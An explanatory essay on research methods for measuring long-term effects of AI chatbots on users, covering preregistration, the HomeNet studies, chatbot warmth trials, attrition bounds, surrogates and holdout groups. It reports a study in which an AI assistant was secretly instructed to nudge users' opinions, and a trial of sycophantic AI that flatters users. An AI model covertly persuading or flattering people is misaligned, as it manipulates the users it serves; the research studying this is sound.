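Corrections are useful only if readers know how many tests the researchers ran. Preregistration helps because it creates a dated public record of the hypotheses and planned analyses before anyone sees the outcomes. Velez and colleagues filed their preregistration on August 6, 2026, the day after the hidden persuasion began, and updated it on September 22, before the final survey opened.

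Their main result shows why this matters. They had registered a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the expected direction, and it gave a p-value of 0.025. A two-sided test would have given about 0.05, right at the threshold. The one-sided test is reasonable because they chose it before seeing the data. If they had switched to it afterward, readers should have given the result much less weight.

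Few long studies go exactly to plan. Velez and colleagues list six deviations:

| What changed | What it means for the results |
|---|---|
| They added economics news and conversation topics midway | All groups got them, but exposure was higher than it would have been |
| They had not said how they would turn answers into votes for or against | The shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points depend on a later choice |
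| They predicted openings for basic income from only the first four turns of each chat, and ran a required check late | They had already seen preliminary results when they ran the check |
| They compared weekly answers with both groups that had an ordinary assistant, instead of only one | Little, since they report both versions |
| They corrected the questions about the assistant for multiple tests | The evidence had to be stronger than planned |
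| They canceled a second final survey, planned for four weeks later | Nobody knows how long either effect on opinions of basic income lasted |

The third and most delicate deviation concerns the timing of a check. Under the plan, the analysis of predicted openings counted as preregistered only if people with many predicted openings had at least twice as many persuasive conversations as people with few. Velez and colleagues ran this check about 11 hours after the final survey opened. It used only conversation logs, and the ratio was 2.4, so there is little reason to suspect that they adjusted the check to suit the outcome. Readers can judge this only because the researchers disclosed the timing.

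Kelly and colleagues' 2026 guidelines for AI trials are stricter. The 33 guidelines fall under five principles, which are transparency and four kinds of validity, including whether the statistics support the claim. For new causal claims, they lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The effects of hidden persuasion and of the two-week break would not meet this threshold, nor would METR's 2025 slowdown, but the effect of the open conversation about basic income would meet it easily. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given effect at the stricter threshold, a study needs about 70% more participants. The larger sample is worthwhile for a result that may change policy, but requiring it would rule out many useful early studies. For those, it is better to report the estimate with its confidence interval and call it preliminary.

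The guidelines also rank studies by how easily others can check them. At the first level, researchers disclose what they did. At the second, they share their data, code and materials. At the third, an independent party confirms that these are complete and that the code produces the published numbers. The fourth level covers repeating the analysis, trying other analyses and running the study again with new data. Kelly and colleagues cite evidence that about a quarter of articles contain serious coding errors, even in fields that require authors to share data and code.

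AI studies often omit even basic details. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that AI companies often don't report whether participants had a day or a week for a task. At a minimum, a report should give the exact model version, the full instructions to the model, the settings, the dates of any changes and the time participants had. Velez and colleagues published the hidden instruction to their model word for word, so other researchers can test it on newer models.

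## Measuring effects that last or build up

In 1995 and 1996, researchers on Carnegie Mellon University's HomeNet project gave families in Pittsburgh a computer and an internet connection, then recorded how much they went online. *Internet Paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998) followed 169 of these people through their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more came to talk less with their families, their social circles shrank, and they became lonelier and more depressed. *The New York Times* reported the findings under the headline "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace". The researchers called the result a paradox because people used the internet heavily to communicate, and communicating usually does people good.

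The researchers surveyed the families again in February 1998, two to three years after they had gone online. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, by Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, reports that of the earlier links between heavier internet use and worse outcomes, only the link with stress remained. Among 208 people who had answered at least two of the three surveys, heavier use was no longer associated with smaller social circles or less talk at home. It was associated with rising loneliness in the first period but not in the second, and with rising depression in the first period but falling depression in the second. A study that ended in 1997 would have missed these changes.

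### Why the HomeNet results changed

One explanation is that the users changed, perhaps by exploring in their first year and then settling into habits that suited them. Another is that the internet changed. The number of Americans with access at home more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998, so participants' friends and relatives were much more likely to be online, and instant messaging made it easier to reach them.

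The original families also had closer relationships than most people, and few of the people they cared about were online in 1995, so time online could easily have replaced time with them. Finally, the internet may not have caused the loneliness. HomeNet had no control group, and a teenager who falls out with her friends may both go online more and feel lonelier.

Following the same people for longer can't separate the first two explanations, as Kiesler and colleagues acknowledge, because every year of experience was also a year of change in the internet. Their second study, which began in 1998 with just over 400 people who had recently bought a computer or a television, helps a little. Heavier internet use mostly went with better outcomes, including larger social circles and more time with friends and family in person. These people went through the same late period as the original families,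 so the similar results suggest that the internet had changed. But the new group had fewer teenagers and computer novices. Results within the group also differed by personality, with heavier use going with falling loneliness among extraverts but rising loneliness among introverts.

A third study fits the idea that the effect depended on who else was online. *Impact of Internet use on the Other Side of the Digital Divide* followed 117 adults in a low-income Midwestern community for 16 months after they got free home internet access. They averaged 43 minutes online a day but sent only about three emails a week, probably because few of their friends had email. Their internet use had no detectable effect on their well-being or social lives.

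Kiesler and colleagues had hoped to establish causation with an experiment. They randomly offered free internet service to half of the households that had bought a computer, and paid the other half $225 instead. Within six months, 84% of the control households had got online anyway, compared with 94% of the treated ones. This difference was too small to be useful, so the researchers merged the groups and went back to comparing heavy and light users. Researchers who try to keep a control group away from AI for a year should expect many of its members to start using it anyway.

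### Four ways an effect can change over time

Researchers who ask about "long-term effects" may want to know whether an effect lasts after people stop using a chatbot, builds up with use, fades as the novelty wears off, or appears only later. Suppose people use a chatbot for four weeks and then stop. The effect in each week is the difference between the treatment and control groups in that week, here in standard deviations:

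| Pattern | Week 1 | Week 4 (last week of use) | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts after use ends | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Builds up with use | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Fades with novelty | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Appears late | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

A study that surveys people only in week 4 would find the same effect in the first three rows and no effect in the last. Real effects can combine these patterns. Long and colleagues point out that early excitement can distort people's opinion of a tool, and that users need time to learn how it works. A first-week result can therefore be too high or too low.

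Researchers can find out whether an effect builds up with use by randomizing when participants start. Suppose a company gives a chatbot with memory to a random half of the participants in January and to the other half in July, then surveys everyone in August. By then, everyone has the same version and has lived through the same events, but the first group has used the feature for six months longer. Comparing the groups separates changes in users from changes in the technology, which was not possible in the HomeNet study.

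#### Lasting effects

Velez and colleagues secretly instructed some participants' AI assistant to present social media more positively in an assigned conversation before the main treatment in their persuasion experiment. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations at the time and 0.101 three weeks later. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would halve about every four weeks. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on British policy, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over about ten months, halving about every three and a half months. The two rates may differ because the topics did or because both estimates are imprecise, but effects on opinions may also fade quickly at first and more slowly later. Two surveys can't show how the rate of fading changed between them or how the effect will change after the second.

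Researchers sometimes report that an effect grew when their data show only that it lasted. The abstract of the Hong Kong study of moral judgments states that the chatbot's effect strengthened over two weeks. When the chatbot argued for stricter standards, the average rating of how immoral an act was rose from 3.19 to 4.44 right after the conversation and was 4.67 two weeks later. But Teng and colleagues found no significant difference between 4.44 and 4.67, or between the corresponding ratings when the chatbot argued for leniency. Their data are evidence that the shift lasted two weeks, but not that it grew.

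An effect can also seem to outlast its cause when the cause is still present. Zhao and colleagues tested a break from AI and found that loneliness was still lower two weeks after the break, but participants may have kept using AI less.

#### Late effects and effects that build up

Zhao and colleagues also found two effects that seemed to appear late. At the end of the break, the groups did not differ detectably in how competent people felt or how free they felt to make their own choices. Two weeks later, the people who had given up AI scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on both. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such effects may take longer to develop. But an effect that barely changed could also fall just short of significance in one survey and just reach it in the next. A direct test would estimate how much the effect changed between the two surveys, with a confidence interval for that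 change.

Velez and colleagues asked participants about basic income every week to see whether the effect built up. In the seven weekly surveys during the hidden persuasion, the estimated effects ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, with no sign of a rise. If repeated hints from a familiar assistant do gradually persuade people, eight weeks of rare hints were not enough to show it.

### A month with warmer and colder chatbots

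*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that could detect several of these patterns. The researchers asked 2,028 British adults to talk with a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1 70B, which the researchers altered with a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the model's internal activity. They made five versions by changing the pattern's strength. The version at +1 joked, expressed feelings and tried to build a relationship, the one at −1 was cold and formal, and the one at 0 was the ordinary model.

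The researchers could therefore treat warmth like the dose of a drug. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and randomly chose whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

People found the version at +0.5 the most engaging and became most attached to it, while the warmest version put some of them off. A trial that compared only the two extremes would have missed this peak. It matters in practice because Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was near it, at about +0.28.

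Part of the warm versions' appeal was novelty. After the first conversation, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. A developer who chose between them after one conversation would overestimate the long-term advantage of warmth almost threefold.

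Attachment, by contrast, increased. Participants' weekly ratings of how sad they felt when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, somewhat faster with the warm versions. But the rise came mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been a reaction to the end of the study rather than to another week of use. Researchers can check for this by telling a random half of participants early on that they can keep the chatbot afterwards.

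Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether they came to like the chatbot more or less, and to want it more or less. They describe the 23% who wanted it more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. That percentage means little by itself, because ratings vary from week to week and some people would land in this category by chance. The comparison between the randomized groups is more informative. The warm versions added about one person to the category for every 23 who used them, and warm versions combined with personal conversations added one for every 11.

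#### No detectable benefit to health

After four weeks, the warm and cold versions had the same estimated effect on emotional health, a combination of depression, anxiety and general well-being (difference 0 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). For social health, which combined loneliness and social contact, the difference was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make a large average effect of warmth unlikely, but they don't rule out serious harm to a few people or an effect that all the versions share.

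People who discussed personal matters for a month ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. That could mean that the personal conversations did harm or that the political ones did some good. Kirk and colleagues therefore compared both groups with 1,506 people from a separate study who had talked with the chatbot only once, a month earlier. People who had discussed politics every weekday were doing better than this third group, and people who had discussed personal matters were doing about the same. This suggests that the political conversations helped and the personal ones had little effect. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies, so the groups may have differed from the start. Randomly assigning people within a single study to have either one conversation or twenty would have avoided this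 problem.

The two studies also leave some doubt about which effects need repeated conversations. A month with a warm version of the AI made people about 5 points more likely to believe that AI is really conscious, while a single conversation had no detectable effect. But the single-conversation group answered a month after its only chat, so that chat may have shifted their beliefs for a week or so before the effect wore off.

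Memory of earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it. The warm versions seemed more personalized even without memory. Akbulut and colleagues (2026) studied personalization over a longer period in *Tailored to you*. Velez and colleagues cite that paper among their reasons for thinking that people might trust a familiar, personalized chatbot more and so be more easily persuaded by it. In Velez and colleagues' own experiment, hidden persuasion had an effect of 0.060 standard deviations on people who had trusted the assistant beforehand and 0.021 on the others, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

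A three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that sycophantic AI, which flatters and agrees with its users, made dealing with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. Zhao and colleagues list this trial and Kirk's among those that found little change in broader well-being. Perhaps a few weeks of chatbot use change how people feel about particular relationships before changing how they feel about life in general. Researchers who measure only general well-being could then miss an early sign of trouble.

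### Heavy use inside a randomized trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes data from 981 people in a trial that MIT ran with OpenAI. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and participants decided how much longer to chat. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

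People spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day on the chatbot, so most did little more than the minimum, but one person averaged almost 28. Those who spent more time on it ended up lonelier, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting scores.

Although this result comes from a randomized trial, it is a correlation. Chance determined who got a voice and who got which topics, but participants chose how many minutes to chat. Suppose the chatbot has no effect on anyone's loneliness. During the month, 10 of 100 participants go through a breakup, become one point lonelier on a four-point scale and start chatting for 15 minutes a day. The other 90 chat for 5 minutes a day and stay as lonely as they were. Heavier use is then correlated with increased loneliness. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't remove this correlation,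 because the breakups came later.

How long people choose to chat can also distort the comparison between randomized conditions. Text users chatted for 4.4 minutes a day on average, and users of the expressive voice for 6.2. Fang and colleagues held time constant when they compared the conditions, and found that voice users were slightly less lonely than text users. But someone who types to a chatbot for six minutes a day is unusually keen, whereas six minutes is typical for someone using the expressive voice. Holding time constant therefore lost the benefit of random assignment. The researchers could have kept that benefit by comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, however long they chatted.

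Everyone in the trial used a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Emotional dependence was first measured after a week of use, so the baseline already includes any increase from the first few days.

To learn whether using AI more causes loneliness, researchers have to randomize the amount of use. They could pay half the participants to use it for 5 minutes a day and the other half for 30, then compare the two groups as assigned, regardless of how long people actually used it. This would still measure the effect of paid use, which may differ from the effect of use people choose because they are lonely.

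#### Following people who already have a companion

Researchers need panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, to measure the effects of a two-year attachment to an AI companion. No trial can randomly assign someone to such an attachment. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Living with AI companions* that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being, partly because people who keep using a companion have less contact with other people.

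In a panel, researchers can compare each person with herself at other times. If she is lonelier in the months when she uses her AI companion more, her personality can't be the reason, since it was the same throughout. But a bereavement or a new job could still change both her loneliness and her use. Researchers can also check which change tends to come first, as Folk and Dunn (2026) did when they asked whether turning to AI for companionship predicts loneliness and vice versa. The order is useful evidence but not proof of cause, because someone who senses that a relationship is about to end may turn to a chatbot before the loneliness begins.

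Panels and trials therefore have opposite weaknesses. Kirk and colleagues know that the lottery caused the differences they found, but they studied people who were new to their chatbot and had it for a month. Zhang and colleagues studied real attachments but can't be sure what caused the decline. The AI deactivation study falls between the two because it randomly assigned people with established habits to take a break.

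### When one group loses more people

The longer a study lasts, the more people leave it. If 5% of the remaining participants drop out each month, only 54% are left after a year. Attrition makes the estimate less precise, but it is a more serious problem when it differs between the groups, because the people who remain in each group are then no longer comparable.

In the AI deactivation study, 263 of the 306 people assigned to the two-week break answered the last survey of the main study (85.9%), compared with 237 of the 319 in the control group (74.3%). More people in the break group probably stayed because they could earn a much larger bonus. If the extra people who stayed were unusually sociable, the break would look more helpful than it was.

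The economist David Lee proposed a way in 2009 to calculate how bad this could be. It assumes that assignment affects dropout in only one direction. Here, that means anyone who would have finished in the control group would also have finished in the treatment group. The treated finishers then include some extra people who would have left if the lottery had put them in the control group. Their share is:

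(263/306 − 237/319) / (263/306) = 13.6%

That is about 36 of the 263. Nobody knows which 36, so the researcher tries both extremes. First she removes the 36 loneliest people from the treated group and compares the rest with the control group. Then she puts them back and removes the 36 least lonely instead. The two results, called Lee bounds, enclose the true effect on people who would have finished in either group.

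If we assume, for illustration, that loneliness follows a normal distribution, removing 13.6% of people from one end moves the group's average by 0.25 standard deviations. The estimated effect was −0.10, so the bounds are −0.35 and +0.15, and in the worst case (+0.15) the break made people lonelier.

These bounds exaggerate the uncertainty, and they don't come from the study's actual data. Zhao and colleagues knew how lonely everyone was at the start, so it would have shown if the extra finishers had been much less lonely than the others. If loneliness at the start and the end had a correlation of 0.8, the possible shift would fall from 0.25 to 0.15, and the bounds would be −0.25 and +0.05. The estimate of −0.10 also averages four surveys, including early answers from people who later left. But the bounds don't include the ordinary margin of error, which would widen them.

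Zhao and colleagues got similar results from two checks of their own. Their main analysis used every answer people gave before leaving, and the second gave more weight to finishers who resembled those who had left. Both assume that people who look alike in the data would have had similar outcomes whether they stayed or left. Lee's method does not need this assumption, but it allows for an extreme and implausible case in which the larger bonus kept only the least lonely people in the study. The finding more likely than not holds despite the dropout, but its exact size is not settled.

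Equal dropout across groups is reassuring, but it doesn't guarantee that the comparison is unbiased. In the hidden-persuasion experiment, the response rates of the three groups differed by less than half a percentage point. Velez and colleagues also compared the people who left each group on 20 characteristics and found no sign that they differed. But a study could still lose annoyed people from one group and an equal number of bored people from the other. Assignment would then have caused different kinds of people to leave each group, and Lee's method would miss the resulting bias because it trims nobody when dropout rates are equal.

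It is better to prevent the problem. Researchers can pay both groups the same amount for surveys, and pay the most for the last one. They can also follow up with a random sample of the people who leave. The deactivation study lost 125 people. Offering $50 each to 40 of them, chosen at random, would have cost at most $2,000. If nearly all 40 had answered, each could have represented about three of the people who left.

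### Predicting effects years ahead

Trials of chatbots typically last weeks, as Mitchell and colleagues note, while parents and regulators want to know about years. One way to bridge the gap is to use a surrogate outcome, an early measure that predicts the later one. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang described in 2019 how to combine several surrogates into an index:

1. Find a dataset that follows people for years and contains both the early measures and the final outcome.
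2. Use it to work out how the early measures predict the final outcome.
3. Apply that prediction to everyone in the short experiment.
4. Compare the average prediction in the treatment and control groups.

They tested this on a job-training program in California whose effects on employment over nine years were already known. Employment in the first year and a half predicted those effects well.

The method depends on the strong assumption that the treatment affects the final outcome only through the early measures. Suppose a month with a companion chatbot cuts the time people spend with friends by two hours a week, and that in an older survey, people who saw their friends for one hour less a week were 0.05 standard deviations lonelier two years later. The method would predict that the chatbot makes people 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 standard deviations lonelier after two years. That prediction is too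 low if the chatbot also makes people less patient with their friends, and too high if the chatbot comforts them in ways that friends don't.

Doctors learned this from a group of heart drugs. After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. When researchers later ran a large trial, two of the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, but patients who took those drugs were more likely to die than patients who didn't.

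The relationship between the early and late measures must also be the same in both datasets. Anyone who had used HomeNet's data from 1995 to 1997 to predict how internet use would affect people's loneliness in 1999 would have wrongly predicted harm, because the internet changed in between. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, how much people enjoyed their first conversation with a warm chatbot greatly overstated how much they would enjoy the twentieth. Companies may still be tempted to use enjoyment of the first conversation as a surrogate, because they can measure it cheaply.

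Surrogates are therefore most useful for deciding which short experiments are worth a long follow-up. Time spent with other people and continued AI use after payments stop are probably better surrogates than satisfaction, because they are closer to the harms people worry about.

### Keeping a comparison group for a year

A company can measure a long-term effect directly by keeping a holdout group, a small random share of users who don't get a new feature when everyone else does. Suppose a company gives its chatbot a more expressive voice but leaves 1% of its 50 million users with the old one for a year. With 500,000 people in the holdout, the company can detect very small differences in use, and it can survey a few thousand people from each group about loneliness. The holdout still provides a comparison after the point when a phased introduction would have given everyone the feature.

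The company has to decide whether the holdout group goes without one new feature or all of them. If the same 1% of users go without every change for a year, the company can measure the combined effect of the year's changes but can't tell which change was responsible. The combined effect may be more useful to a regulator, since ten changes whose individual effects are too small to detect could still have a noticeable effect together.

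People in a holdout who dislike the old voice may leave for a competitor, which brings back the problem of attrition, so the company should also survey people who close their accounts. It should not withhold safety fixes from anyone. Managers may want to end the holdout early because it annoys customers, so outside researchers who rely on it should get its end date in writing.

### Follow-ups that depend on the first result

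Researchers without a company's help can survey their participants again. Velez and colleagues planned a second final survey but canceled it because the first effect was small. This is understandable for the hidden arguments, whose effect of 0.034 standard deviations would have been almost impossible to track as it faded. But the single open conversation had an effect ten times as large, and how long it lasted matters for judging whether such conversations are dangerous. They had paid $10 per person for the first final survey, so surveying the 1,406 people in that comparison again would have cost about $14,000.

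If researchers follow up only when the first result is large, they will miss effects that appear late. The follow-ups they do run will also exaggerate how quickly effects fade. Suppose a chatbot has a permanent effect of 0.10 standard deviations, and many teams study it with a standard error of 0.05. Only the teams whose first estimate is statistically significant do a second survey. Their first estimates average about 0.14, because chance helped push them over the significance threshold. Their second estimates average 0.10, so the effect seems to have shrunk by more than a quarter.

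To measure whether an effect lasts, researchers need to commit to follow-up dates before seeing any results and set aside money for the follow-ups. They also need permission to contact participants again, which is easiest to get in the original consent form. Two follow-ups, for example after a month and after a year, are much better than one, because the first shows how fast the effect is fading and the second shows whether any of it remains.

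If a study hides something from participants, researchers who debrief them before the follow-up can only measure the effects that remain after the correction. But waiting leaves participants believing something false for longer. A reasonable compromise is to immediately correct anything that could hurt them, and to delay the rest of the debriefing by a few weeks if the ethics board agrees and participants knew from the start that they would learn some details later.

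### Effects on everyone at once

Some long-term effects would never appear in a trial that randomizes individuals, however long it ran, because they affect the treatment and control groups equally. For example, if AI leads employers to expect more work from everyone, and stress rises by 0.3 standard deviations in both groups, the estimated effect on stress will be zero.

Other changes affect institutions rather than individuals. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025), which drew on a workshop with 13 academics, regulators and others, warns that groups may gradually hand decisions over to AI, either on purpose, as when a government delegates tax policy, or by coming to depend on it. Researchers can't expose some taxpayers to a change in how their government sets taxes and keep others as a comparison, because the change applies to the whole country.

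Researchers can compare whole towns, industries or countries that adopt AI at different times. But there are far fewer countries than people, and the countries that adopt AI early differ from the rest in many ways. Pi and colleagues recommend combining long-running studies with ethnography, in which researchers spend time among the people they study, and with reviews that researchers keep updating as evidence arrives. This evidence will be less certain than a trial's, but a trial can't answer the question.

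Such comparisons also need measurements from before the change. The HomeNet researchers surveyed families just before they went online. It is too late to do this for ordinary chatbots in most rich countries, but it is still possible for uses that have barely begun, such as AI agents that negotiate or buy things for people. It would be cheap to start surveying people now, before these uses spread, about how they spend their time, whom they ask for help and how much they trust one another.
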